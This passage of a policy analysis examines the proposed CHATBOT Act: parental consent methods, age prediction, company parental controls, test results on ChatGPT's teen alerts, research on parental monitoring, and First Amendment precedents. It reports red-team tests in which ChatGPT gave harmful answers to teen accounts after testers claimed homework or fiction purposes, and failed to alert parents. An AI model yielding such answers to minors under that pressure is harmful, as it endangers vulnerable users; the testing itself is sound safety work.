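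The FTC's rule under COPPA, last amended in 2025, lists nine methods of obtaining verifiable parental consent, and a company can ask the agency to approve others.

| Method | What the company collects | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Signed form sent by post, fax or scan | Name, signature and contact details | That someone signed; a teenager could have done it |
| Card or online payment that notifies the account holder | Payment details | Access to the account; the holder may notice and object |
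| Call to trained staff | Voice and answers | That the caller sounds like an adult |
| Video call with trained staff | Face, voice and answers | That the caller is probably an adult |
| Government identification checked against a database | Details from the document | That the document belongs to a real adult, but not who sent it |
| Multiple-choice questions about a person's history | Answers about, for example, old addresses | Familiarity with an adult's past |
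| Photo identification matched to a picture of the face | Document and face image | Good evidence of an adult's identity |
| Email with a further confirming step | Email address and a reply | Control of an email account |
| Text message with a further confirming step | Phone number and a reply | Control of a phone |

A company may use the email and text methods only if it does not disclose the child's personal information to others, except as needed to run the service. If it uses either of the two methods that involve identity documents, it must delete the documents promptly after the check.

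None of the nine methods requires a birth certificate or a custody order. An 18-year-old brother with a driving licence and a phone camera could pass even the face match. The methods show, with varying reliability, that an adult took part, and the company infers from the circumstances that the adult is the parent. That inference will be right in most families, but it is weakest when a teenager is trying to avoid involving his parents, which is when consent matters most.

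The FTC also designed these methods for younger children. The questions about a person's history must be too hard for a child of 12 or under in the same household to answer. A 16-year-old may well know where his mother lived before he was born, and he can open a second email account in a couple of minutes.

In 2024 the FTC rejected a proposed parental consent method that would have estimated from a selfie whether the person consenting was an adult, though it left the applicants free to reapply. Even a perfect age estimate would not have shown that the person was the child's parent.

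The April text gives companies some protection by accepting COPPA-style "reasonable efforts" as compliance with the teen consent rules. If a girl forged her father's reply to a confirmation email, the company could answer that it had used an approved method correctly. This weakens the argument that requiring consent would force companies to demand identity documents, since the cheapest lawful method may need little more than an email address. But a determined teenager can easily get past that method.

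The clause does not protect a company that wrongly treated a teen as an adult and so never asked for consent. It is also too broad, because it covers all the requirements of its subsection, including the locked settings for teens without family accounts. Read literally, it would let a company that asked for consent properly leave those settings unlocked. A court would probably reject that reading, but Congress could prevent the argument by limiting the clause to notice and consent.

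### How chatbot companies already estimate age

Some companies did not wait for a federal law. In January 2026 OpenAI began using software to predict which ChatGPT users are under 18. The software uses the age a user has given, how long the account has existed, what times of day the user is active and how they use the service over time. If it predicts that a user is a minor, or if OpenAI lacks enough information to be confident, the user gets the version with teen protections. An adult placed there by mistake can appeal through Persona, an outside firm, by taking a selfie or, in some cases, showing government identification.

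Character.AI combined its own age-prediction software with outside age checks when it ended open-ended chats for minors. Since 2025, Google has estimated the ages of some American account holders from signals such as their searches and the YouTube videos they watch. EFF notes that Anthropic does not allow minors to use Claude. The company asks users to confirm that they are at least 18 and uses software to flag conversations in which someone claims to be younger.

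So EFF is right that legal risk and public criticism can lead companies to estimate ages even when no law requires it. But this also reduces the bill's effect, at least on the largest companies. OpenAI would not have to build an age-prediction system because of the CHATBOT Act, though a small company that now relies on a birth date might feel that it had to.

The bill would, however, make mistakes about age more harmful. Today, an adult whom ChatGPT misclassifies as a teenager keeps his account but gets stricter filters. The bill would require companies to close unapproved teen accounts and delete their data. That requirement would not apply to him, but a company relying on its software could not tell him from an actual teenager. If he missed the emails asking him to prove his age, he could lose years of conversations.

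### How many adults would have to prove their age

If a service had 100 million users, 10 million of them minors, and its software wrongly flagged 5 percent of the adults as minors, 4.5 million adults would have to prove their age or accept a teenager's account. The other 85.5 million adults would never have to show a document, though the software would have analysed their behaviour too.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the share of adults its system wrongly flags as minors. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. At that rate, the service in the example would miss 1.2 million minors and correctly flag 8.8 million. If it also flagged 4.5 million adults, about a third of the people it flagged would be adults.

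Better public measurements exist for software that estimates age from a face. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tested six such programs in 2024. The lowest average error on a large set of visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

With an average error of 3.1 years, the software is much more likely to mistake a 19-year-old for a minor than a 50-year-old. Suppose the 100 million users are spread evenly between the ages of 13 and 62, all of them show their faces, and the errors follow a bell curve and are as likely to be too high as too low. With a cut-off at 18, the software would mistake about 3.1 million adults, or 3.4 percent, for minors. Nearly all of them would be under 30. It would also mistake about 2.7 million minors for adults.

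The company could miss fewer minors by asking everyone who looks younger than 25 for further proof of age. Only about 100,000 minors would then get through, but roughly 14 million adults would have to prove their age some other way. Better software would reduce both kinds of error, but as long as it makes mistakes, the company has to choose between missing more minors and troubling more adults. A law that heavily penalises the first and not the second pushes the company towards the higher cut-off.

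These results are rough. Such programs tend to estimate teenagers' ages more accurately than older people's, and the best ones have improved since 2024, so the errors around 18 may be smaller. But a selfie taken in a dark bedroom is harder to judge than a visa photograph, and a teenager can point the phone at an older sister instead.

### What would settle the question

The FTC could issue guidance on when knowledge is "fairly implied". It would be most useful if it covered whether a company must analyse the conversations it stores, and what it must do when its own software estimates that a user is probably 16. But the agency might not use guidance to discourage age checks. In February 2026 it announced that it would not enforce COPPA's consent requirement against general-audience services that collect a user's data only to determine age, as long as they met conditions on security, accuracy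 and deletion. The FTC wanted to encourage age verification, and a company worried about the CHATBOT Act could reasonably respond by checking its users' ages.

Congress could settle more of this question by adding a safe harbour, a clause that protects companies that take specified steps. A company might be protected if it asked every new user for a birth date without hinting at the right answer, followed any age signal from the phone, and acted when a user plainly stated a younger age. It would then have no legal reason to scan faces. Ten-year-olds who lied consistently would still get through, as they often do now. EFF cites studies finding that most under-13s with social media accounts opened them with a parent's consent, so in many homes the parent would know about the lie.

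The House's willful disregard standard would also reduce the pressure, but less predictably, because companies would still have to guess how much they could safely ignore.

State laws may offer the best evidence of what companies actually do. The California Legislature's summary of the companion chatbot law it passed in 2025 describes duties towards a user whom the operator "knows is a minor". That law took effect in January 2026, the month OpenAI started predicting users' ages. The timing is weak evidence that the law prompted the change, because OpenAI had announced its plan the previous September, before the governor signed the law and a few weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued. Fear of lawsuits over deaths may have influenced the company more than any legal test of whether it knows a user is a minor.

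Smaller companies that nobody has sued would be a better comparison. EFF's prediction will look much better if they have started asking Californians for selfies after a year or two under such laws, and too strong if they still rely on a birth date, although the CHATBOT Act's broader standard could still push them further. Another California law, due to take effect in January 2027, requires operating systems to pass a user's age bracket to apps, based on what the person setting up the device entered. A company whose app receives this signal is treated as knowing the user's age range. A chatbot company could then learn a 14-year-old's age bracket without asking for a document, if whoever set up the phone told the truth.

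## Whether parental controls protect children: company tools, take-up and evidence

Several chatbot companies already let parents supervise teenagers' accounts, and some of these tools resemble the family accounts in the bill. These tools' record so far is the best available indication of how family accounts would work.

### What companies offer in December 2026

OpenAI offers the widest set of controls. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent and a teenager link their accounts when one accepts the other's invitation. The parent can then block ChatGPT during "quiet hours", turn off its saved memories, voice mode or image generation, and make new chats start in a study mode that gives hints before answers. There is no daily limit on use, so a teenager whose quiet hours run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. could still chat all afternoon.

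Parents cannot read the conversations. OpenAI notifies them only in limited situations, mainly when its trained reviewers find a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating. The notice describes the type of concern without quoting the chat.

Many of the settings are permissive by default. Quiet hours are off, memory is on in most regions, and OpenAI may use the teenager's chats to improve its models unless the parent objects. The bill's April text would set time and memory limits to their strictest by default. But some of ChatGPT's protections apply without any action by a parent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically puts known and suspected minors into the teen version.

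Google's Gemini comes closest to the bill's rule for young children. Google says parents can give a child under 13 access by switching it on in Family Link, its app for supervising children's accounts. The parent gets an email when the child first uses it. EFF wrote in its critique that children under 13 may not use Gemini, which may once have been true, since Google is still extending access gradually and does not offer it to supervised accounts in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

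Gemini has no chat log for parents. Google does not let children under 13 use Keep Activity, the setting that saves older users' chats to their accounts. A younger child's account may therefore hold no lasting record of chats, and the bill would require Google to create one.

Meta shows parents the broad topics that their teenagers discuss with its chatbot. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* describes a list of up to ten topics from the past seven days, which the teenager can also see. One topic, "Health and Well-being", covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare and substance use, so a parent could not tell from the list whether a teenager had asked about a sprained ankle or an overdose. Parents can limit time on Instagram, Facebook or Messenger as a whole, but Meta lists no separate limit for the chatbot.

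Character.AI gives parents less control. A teenager may invite a "trusted adult", who can see how long the teenager spends in the app but cannot set a limit or read messages, according to a help page reprinted by k-ID, a company that handles age checks and parental links for other services. The person invited must prove that they are an adult, but apparently not that they are the teenager's parent. Character.AI has imposed stricter rules itself. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, reports a two-hour daily limit for teenagers and no open-ended chats for under-18s since November 2025.

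Microsoft's Family Safety app can limit time on devices and apps, but Microsoft does not appear to let parents see what a teenager writes to Copilot. Anthropic does not allow minors to use Claude, so it has no teen accounts for parents to supervise.

The last column of the table shows where the April text would demand more.

| Service | Minimum age | Time limits | What parents see | Memory control | Can a teen unlink? | What the bill would add |
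|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 | Quiet hours, off at first | Alerts about serious concerns | On or off | Yes; parent is told | Full log, daily limit, adjustable memory, strict defaults |
| Gemini | None, if a parent allows it in Family Link | Family Link limits for Android devices and apps | Email at first use | None listed for parents | Only with a parent's approval, Google said in January 2026 | Full log, adjustable memory, alerts about evasion |
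| Character.AI | 13, but 18 for open-ended chat | Two hours a day, set by the company | Time spent | None listed for parents | Yes; parent is told | Full log and parental limits, if it let minors chat again |
| Meta AI in Instagram | 13 | For the whole app | Up to ten topics a week | None listed for parents | Yes | Possibly nothing, because chat is not Instagram's primary function |
| Copilot | 13 | Through Family Safety | Apparently nothing | None apparent for parents | Depends on Family Safety settings | Full log, adjustable memory, alerts about evasion |
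| Claude | 18 | None for parents | Nothing | None for parents | No link exists | Nothing, while Anthropic bars minors |

Ambrose is partly right to argue that most platforms already offer controls such as time limits. Parents can restrict hours on most services that admit teenagers, though they often have to do it through the phone or a larger app. None of the six services gives parents a transcript, so transcript access, the bill's most contested control, would also change current practice the most.

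### How many parents use the controls

None of the six companies appears to have published the share of parents who use its chatbot controls. The closest figure comes from Snapchat, whose Family Center lets parents switch off its chatbot, My AI, among other things. Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, told senators in January 2024 that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and about 400,000 of them, or 2 percent, had linked their accounts to a parent's.

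Take-up was somewhat higher on Instagram. The *Washington Post* reported the same month that fewer than 10 percent of teenage Instagram users had parental supervision by the end of 2022. Of the parents who supervised, a single-digit percentage had changed any of their child's settings. The paper relied on people familiar with the matter, since Meta had not published the numbers.

Parents use general device controls much more than supervision inside apps. In a 2025 survey for the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit with members from the technology industry, about half of parents said they used controls on their children's tablets, and slightly fewer said they did on smartphones. Parents may overstate their use, and some of the gap exists because device controls take less effort. A parent sets up a tablet once, while supervision inside apps requires a separate invitation for each app.

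These figures can be used to compare the reach of two parts of the bill that its supporters tend to praise together. The locked defaults would cover every teenager whom a company recognises as a minor and whose parent consents, but the chat log and alerts would cover only those whose parents also open a family account.

Suppose 1,000 teenagers have accounts with one chatbot and all their parents consent. If the company mistakes 12 percent of them for adults, it recognises 880 as teenagers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that ChatGPT's age-prediction system had that error rate at one point.

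| Share of parents who open a family account | Teens with a log and alerts | Teens with locked defaults only | Teens treated as adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent, as on Snapchat | 18 | 862 | 120 |
| 10 percent, slightly above Instagram | 88 | 792 | 120 |
| 50 percent, roughly as on tablets | 440 | 440 | 120 |

After opening a family account, a parent still has to read the log. If one in ten of these parents did so regularly, they would be reading the conversations of about two teenagers at Snapchat's take-up rate, and of 44 at the highest rate in the table.

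Take-up under the bill would probably exceed 2 percent. Parents of Snapchat users had to discover the tool and get their teenager to accept, whereas under the bill every parent would be offered a family account when asked for consent. The locked settings would give parents another reason to accept, but many might open an account only to get rid of that nuisance and never look at the log. High take-up in the Government Accountability Office's study would then not show that parents knew more about their children's use of chatbots.

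The weak point of the defaults is that a teenager whom the company mistakes for an adult gets neither the defaults nor the log. The April defaults also do little about what a chatbot writes, so the 862 teenagers in the first row would depend on the August duties for protection against a dangerous answer. If Cruz's description of those duties is right, the parents of these 862 would get no notice about suicide either.

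### Whether the alerts arrive

Two groups tested ChatGPT's parental alerts this autumn, and both found that they often failed.

Common Sense Media's test, published in October as the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, was unusually well designed. The testers ran a full set of prompts on teen accounts in July and early August. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, they ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, which let them see what the new version had changed. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all.

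The testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The testers suspect that the system responds more to a build-up of worrying messages than to the severity of any single one, which would make a child writing about suicide for the first time the least likely to trigger an alert.

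Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts in total. Comparing that total with the 450 prompts is a poor way to judge the alerts, because nobody would want a separate alert for each message in the same conversation. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is stronger evidence of a problem with them.

OpenAI replied that the test did not accurately reflect its safeguards. Alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and the company said most of the testing may have finished before then. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), relayed this reply from Reuters, along with Common Sense Media's answer that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough and still received no alerts in time.

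In the second test, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, linked four pairs of accounts, one each in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland, and waited at least a day before starting. According to Brinsa, warnings reached the British and Irish parents within 15 minutes of the researchers first raising suicide or self-harm. The American and Canadian parents got none, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days, so a delay of a few hours cannot explain the missing warnings. With only one pair per country, nobody can tell whether location played a part or the system is erratic.

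No parent in that test received an alert about eating disorders either, even though the researchers judged half of ChatGPT's first answers on the subject harmful. The Youth AI Safety Institute had received an eating disorder alert a month earlier, on a paid account. The Center for Countering Digital Harm used the free version, but one alert is too little evidence to conclude that the type of account explains the different results.

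When OpenAI introduced its parental controls in September 2025, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested them and waited about a day for an alert. The 15 minutes in Britain and Ireland would be a large improvement if OpenAI could deliver it reliably.

Common Sense Media runs the Youth AI Safety Institute partly on money from the AI industry, including makers of products it tests. The Center for Countering Digital Harm campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies. The two groups have different interests, but both found cases in which parents had linked their accounts to their child's and received no alerts.

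The sponsors of the August substitute have not said how many dangerous conversations a company must catch, so a company with ChatGPT's current system might comply with the duty to notify parents.

### How easily teenagers get round the controls

Fowler got past ChatGPT's parental controls in a few minutes by logging out and opening a new account on the same computer. According to OpenAI's instructions, a teenager can also unlink their account from the parent's at any time. The parent learns of this but immediately loses the settings and alerts.

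Children can also get around the controls by giving a false age. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered some test accounts as adults and used them over many days. ChatGPT never moved them into the teen version, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. OpenAI's software may need more time or evidence to make that switch, but under the bill a state could well argue that the company knew the user's age.

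The testers could bypass some settings without any deception. Parents can schedule study hours, during which new chats start in study mode, but the testers left study mode by deleting the prefix "@study" from their message. A new option labelled "Show me the answer" also let them skip the tutoring. Getting around homework rules is less serious than a missed warning, but both workarounds show that a control can do much less than its name suggests.

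ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual role-play in the institute's tests, and parents did not have to do anything to get that protection. But after the launch, it failed to refer a teenager to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have.

The bill would improve on some of this by letting parents receive an alert when a minor tries to evade a control, and the April text gives teenagers no right to unlink. But a company can report only what it detects. If a boy opens a second account as a 25-year-old, or uses a friend's, his father's dashboard will show little or no chatbot use and no attempt to evade the controls.

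### What time limits could do

In their Senate Commerce Committee summary, the sponsors worry about long conversations, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. Short conversations can also produce harmful answers. The Center for Countering Digital Harm opened a fresh chat for each of its questions, and its researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful. When the first answer was safe, they kept trying for up to 20 minutes, often by claiming that the question was for homework or fiction. By the end, 98 of the 120 tests had produced a harmful answer.

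The researchers chose hard questions and pressed for answers, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use. But they do show that even a limit of half an hour a day would leave a determined teenager enough time to do the same.

Most teenagers would rarely reach such a limit. OpenAI says its teenage users spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that less than 2 percent chat for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average includes many teenagers who only look something up, and excludes those OpenAI mistakes for adults. If it is roughly right, a daily limit would affect a small group of heavy users, who may well be the ones parents should worry about. Teenagers' use of companion chatbots could be very different.

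OpenAI also reports that nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes. Without a comparison group this means little, because many of those chats would have ended that soon anyway.

TikTok ran a better test of a soft limit, using a prompt that appeared after 60 minutes and that teenagers could dismiss with a passcode. Average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal documents that became public in 2024 through a lawsuit by Kentucky. Only a parent could change the CHATBOT Act's limit, so it should reduce use of the account far more. TikTok's result is a good argument for locking the setting, at least for teenagers who would otherwise dismiss the prompt.

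Hard limits may not reduce heavy use. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online video games on most days. A 2023 study by David Zendle and colleagues examined more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had fallen afterwards. The data did not identify which players were minors, so a fall among children could have gone unnoticed. Minors could also have evaded the limit by borrowing adults' accounts.

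The evidence on whether less time with chatbots would make teenagers feel better comes from other media. In a Danish trial published in 2024, Jesper Schmidt-Persson and colleagues randomly assigned half of 89 volunteer families, with 181 children in total, to cut their leisure screen time to three hours a week per person for two weeks. The children in those families then scored 1.67 points better than the others on a 40-point scale of emotional and behavioural difficulties, a moderate effect. In a smaller American trial from 2018, Melissa Hunt and colleagues limited students to ten minutes a day on each of three social media apps. After three weeks, these students were less lonely and depressed than those who carried on as usual.

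Both trials are encouraging, but the participants had volunteered, and in Denmark the parents also gave up their own screens. Teenagers may react differently if a parent locks one of their apps but keeps using other apps themselves. Social media also exposes teenagers to comparison with their peers, which a chatbot mostly does not, so cutting back on chatbots could help less. If the chatbot has taken the place of friends, though, cutting back could help more.

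Meta's own survey of about 1,000 teenagers and their parents, made public in a Los Angeles trial in early 2026, found little association between parental supervision and how well teenagers controlled their social media use. Parents may supervise more when a child is already struggling, which would hide any benefit.

Another gap in the bill's time limits is that they apply to each company's chatbot separately. A 14-year-old allowed an hour a day on each of four chatbots has four hours in total, and no company has to track that total. Limits set on the phone itself can cover several apps together, which is a reason for parents to use them even if the bill passes.

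### What monitoring does to what parents know

Many studies found that teenagers whose parents knew where they were and what they were doing got into less trouble. Psychologists once took this as good evidence for watching teenagers closely. But in 2000 Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr studied 703 14-year-olds in Sweden and their parents, and found that most of the parents' knowledge came from what the children chose to tell them. Parents' questions and rules contributed much less.

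Kerr, Stattin and William Burk tested this again in 2010 with 938 seventh and eighth graders over two years. What the children told their parents predicted both what the parents later knew and how the children's delinquency changed, while the parents' control and questioning predicted neither.

Those parents had nothing like a chat log, which doesn't depend on the child's willingness to talk. A parent who reads one will certainly learn things the child would not have told them, but the child might stop confiding in them.

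Skyler Hawk and colleagues found signs of such a loss in the Netherlands. For three years they followed 497 adolescents, aged about 13 at the start, and both their parents. When adolescents felt that their parents had invaded their privacy, the parents knew less about their lives a year later. For mothers, the researchers traced part of this to the children becoming more secretive.

This is the most worrying result in the research for a parent considering a family account, but it does not exactly match the situation the bill would create. The study measured whether adolescents felt their privacy had been invaded, and a 13-year-old who agreed to the log from the start may feel less invaded than one who discovers her mother reading her diary. However, the April text does not require companies to tell minors about the log, so some would discover it for themselves. The study was also not an experiment,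 so another factor, such as a worsening relationship, could have led parents to snoop and children to withdraw.

Research on monitoring apps supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Arup Kumar Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 215 pairs of parents and teenagers in the United States in 2018. Teenagers whose parents used control apps on their phones reported more online risks, including harassment and unwanted sexual material, than other teenagers. Some parents probably installed the apps after something had gone wrong, since the apps could hardly have caused the harassment.

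Some evidence also supports parental involvement. Kevin Collier and colleagues combined many studies in 2016 and found small links between parents' involvement in their children's media use and better outcomes, such as lower aggression and substance use. Their measures included talking about media with children as well as setting rules. Using a chatbot together with a ten-year-old, as Google recommends, is closer to the involvement they measured than searching the child's chat log.

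All of these studies concern television, social media or teenagers' lives in general. Apparently nobody has yet compared families who can read chatbot transcripts with families who cannot. The difference between social media and chatbots could be important, because teenagers on social media mostly write to other people, but they may tell a chatbot things they have told nobody.

### Full logs, summaries or alerts

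The failures of ChatGPT's alerts are the best practical argument for the log. The American parent in the October test could not have known that a warning should have come. With a full log, that parent could have found the conversation by searching for one word. A log also shows things that no current alert covers, such as a chatbot playing a child's girlfriend or telling him that his family does not understand him.

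But the log helps only if parents check it, and judging by the take-up figures, few would do so often. Alerts take much less effort, since a parent who never opens a dashboard will still read a text message about their child. If companies can make alerts work, they would probably reach more families in time than the log would.

American schools have some experience with this kind of alert, because many use software that scans pupils' work and messages for signs of danger. In a 2023 RAND study, school staff said that alerts had identified pupils at risk of suicide whom nobody would otherwise have noticed, but the researchers found almost no data on how accurate the tools were. The Associated Press later found that a program called Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that school officials had judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues.

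Parents might accept two false alarms for every real one if the subject is suicide, but probably not if they came every week. OpenAI reduces false alarms by having people review serious cases before it sends a notice. But review takes time, and a cautious reviewer will let some real cases pass. Parents cannot judge this trade-off because OpenAI does not publish how many cases its reviewers see or how many notices they send. Congress could require companies to report those numbers, or have someone test the alerts regularly with linked accounts, as the two groups did this autumn.

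Alerts could also conflict with the bill's memory limits if they depend on weeks of chat history, as the Youth AI Safety Institute suspects they do. The April text, referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, avoids this conflict because it requires deletion only from the memory that the chatbot uses to write its replies. A separate safety system could keep using older messages.

Summaries fall between the two, and their value depends on how detailed they are. A mother could see from Meta's ten topics that her daughter had asked about relationships, but that label covers friendships, family, couples and "interactions with AI", so she could not tell whether her daughter had asked how to comfort a friend or had fallen in love with a chatbot. Meta suggests that parents look at the list with their teenager and use it to start a conversation. That is good advice if disclosure is as important as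 the Swedish and Dutch studies suggest, and showing the list to both parent and teenager makes it easier to follow.

A more specific summary could tell the mother, without quoting her daughter, that the girl had spent most of the week talking to one character late at night. That would reveal dependence, which a suicide alert would not detect. The bill's requirement for tools that analyse chats "at scale" might lead companies to build such summaries, but only as a supplement to the transcript.

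The full log seems reasonable for a nine-year-old, since a parent would normally supervise the child anyway and the child has less privacy to lose. For teenagers, the evidence favours reliable alerts and a summary that both parent and teenager can see. A parent with a specific reason to fear for a child could have grounds to ask for more. The April text does not offer families of 16-year-olds this middle option.

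### Where teenagers might go instead

Every control on an account gives a teenager some reason to use a chatbot without an account. A boy who logs out of ChatGPT escapes his time limit but loses his chat history. That loss matters little for homework but a lot if he uses the chatbot as a companion that remembers him, so the teenagers most attached to a chatbot may be the least willing to leave their accounts.

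Teenagers could still move to another service. Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to minors a year ago, but there appear to be no public figures on how many of those teenagers stopped using companion apps and how many switched to another. Some smaller companion apps check only a birth date, and the FTC would have to find them before it could take enforcement action.

Parents can block some of these routes with tools that the bill does not cover. Family Link and Apple's equivalent let them approve each new app and block websites, even those where the child has no account. A parent can use these tools to limit a 12-year-old to one supervised chatbot on the child's own phone, but not on a friend's.

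## Whether the bill would survive a First Amendment challenge

If Congress passed the CHATBOT Act, NetChoice or CCIA would probably sue before it took effect, as both have done against state laws on children's use of the internet. NetChoice's Amy Bos has already outlined the argument to Mollenkamp, calling the bill's approach "state-supervised access to lawful speech". A court could uphold some parts of the bill and strike down others. The AI labels seem fairly likely to survive. The consent rule for teens is more likely to be struck down, though less so than two years ago, because appeals courts have begun to let states enforce similar rules.

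### How courts judge laws that burden speech

The First Amendment protects reading and listening as well as speaking, and minors have these rights too. But many ordinary laws burden speech to some degree, so courts have developed different tests for different laws.

A law is content-based if it depends on what someone says, like a ban on discussing suicide, and content-neutral if it applies regardless of what they say, like a noise limit in a park. Judges decide which kind a law is, then apply one of three levels of review.

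| Level of review | When courts usually apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral laws and, in a similar form, rules on advertising | An important interest, and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary |
| Rational-basis review | Laws that do not restrict protected speech | A reasonable connection to a legitimate aim |

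Most laws fail strict scrutiny, many survive intermediate scrutiny, and nearly all survive rational-basis review. Protecting children counts as a compelling interest, so challenges to laws like this one usually depend on whether the law goes further than it needs to. A judge applying strict scrutiny would ask why Congress did not just require companies to offer family accounts to parents who wanted them. Under intermediate scrutiny, the existence of that milder alternative would not by itself make the bill unconstitutional.

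### The two main Supreme Court precedents

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. California argued that the law only helped parents, who could still buy the games for their children. The majority applied strict scrutiny and held that a legislature cannot create a new category of speech that is off limits to children. It also found California's evidence too weak, because the studies showed at best a correlation between violent games and aggression. Current research on chatbots has much the same weakness.

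In his majority opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia also doubted parental consent laws in general, writing that they impose the government's authority "subject only to a parental veto". The remark is in a footnote and the case did not involve a consent requirement of this kind, so a later court could give it little weight.

Justice Clarence Thomas disagreed. He argued that the founding generation gave parents absolute authority over their children, so freedom of speech did not include a right to speak to minors without going through their parents. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, quotes Thomas's argument at length to defend parent-managed accounts, but does not mention that it comes from a dissent, which no other justice joined. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the CHATBOT Act.

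But Thomas wrote for a six-justice majority in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. The Court applied only intermediate scrutiny. As the National Law Review explains, minors have no right to see such material, and the majority considered the burden on adults incidental to keeping it from minors.

Thayer reads the decision broadly. He argues that if the government may restrict a product in the physical world, it may use ordinary means such as an age check to restrict it online. In *Federal Online Safety Legislation Hits Congress* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that has brought many of the suits against state laws, distinguishes the pornography ruling from laws that limit access to fully protected speech. The firm's narrower reading fits the Court's reasoning better. A 16-year-old has no right to buy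 pornography, but she has a right to read about algebra, contraception or the Russian Revolution, all of which a general chatbot will explain.

### Appeals courts and state consent laws

The same law firm wrote in January 2026 that laws restricting access to protected speech had "consistently failed" in court. That claim was too strong even then, and three sets of rulings now count against it.

Mississippi requires social media sites to verify ages and obtain parental consent before minors open accounts. Federal judge Halil Ozerden blocked the law for several NetChoice members in 2025. He reasoned that parents "already have many tools at their disposal", according to SCOTUSblog, so the state could have chosen something less restrictive. In July the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, suspended his order. The Supreme Court left the law in force in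 August. No justice dissented, but Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025).

Mississippi's defence of its social media restrictions would fit chatbots less well. The state described consent as a guardrail "before minors are exposed to predators", according to *Mississippi urges court to uphold restrictions on children’s access to social media* (Howe, 2025). On a chatbot service, the danger usually comes from the chatbot's replies, so the government would find it harder to claim that it was not regulating speech.

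In November 2025 the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce a law that bars children under 14 from having accounts on some social media platforms and requires parental consent for 14- and 15-year-olds. The majority accepted that the law burdened speech but considered it content-neutral, because whether it covers a platform depends on features such as endless scrolling. They concluded that the law would likely survive intermediate scrutiny.

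The third law requires app stores in Texas to check ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads most apps. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2025) blocked the law under strict scrutiny, describing the material the law restricted as "a vast universe". The Fifth Circuit suspended that ruling on 4 June 2026 in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). Its order treats a download as a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because the user gives personal data in exchange and accepts terms of service. On this view the law would face intermediate scrutiny at most, and the judges thought it might not regulate speech at all.

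CCIA then went to the Supreme Court. Its *Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026) argues that CCIA's members already offer ample protection for children, including parental controls. The justices rejected the application in a single sentence on 6 July. NPR's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026) calls this "at least a tentative signal" in the law's favour, but notes that the order does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

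The free-market Washington Legal Foundation criticises the Texas order in *Computer & Communications Industry Ass’n v. Paxton* (2026), objecting that app stores do more than engage in commercial speech. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*, complains that the court first suspended the injunction without giving reasons, which made the decision almost impossible to appeal. One of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, agreed only with the result, so only two judges backed the reasoning.

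All these appeals court decisions concern whether a state may enforce its law while the case continues. Judges decide this by predicting who will win, and they can change their minds after hearing the full argument.

### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

The government could try to avoid most of this by arguing that a chatbot's replies are not speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over Sewell Setzer's death, Judge Anne Conway wrote in May 2025 that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

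Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation. Barrett reasoned that if people at a company decide to remove certain posts and write an algorithm to do it, the algorithm carries out their choice, but that it might be different if the company left the choice to an AI model. Conway thought chatbots might be an example of the latter, since nobody at Character.AI chose the words its characters wrote.

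The *Garcia* ruling is weak evidence of the emerging trend that Thayer describes. Conway was a trial judge ruling at an early stage of the case, and other courts do not have to follow her. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review her decision.

She also let Character.AI rely on its users' right to receive speech, and this part of the ruling may matter more for the CHATBOT Act. A teenager who asks a chatbot why the First World War started is writing a question and reading an answer. The First Amendment protects both activities, whether or not it protects the software. Thayer replies that a chatbot is no more a public square than "a child's diary". But a law requiring a parent's permission to keep a diary would burden speech, so the comparison does not help him much.

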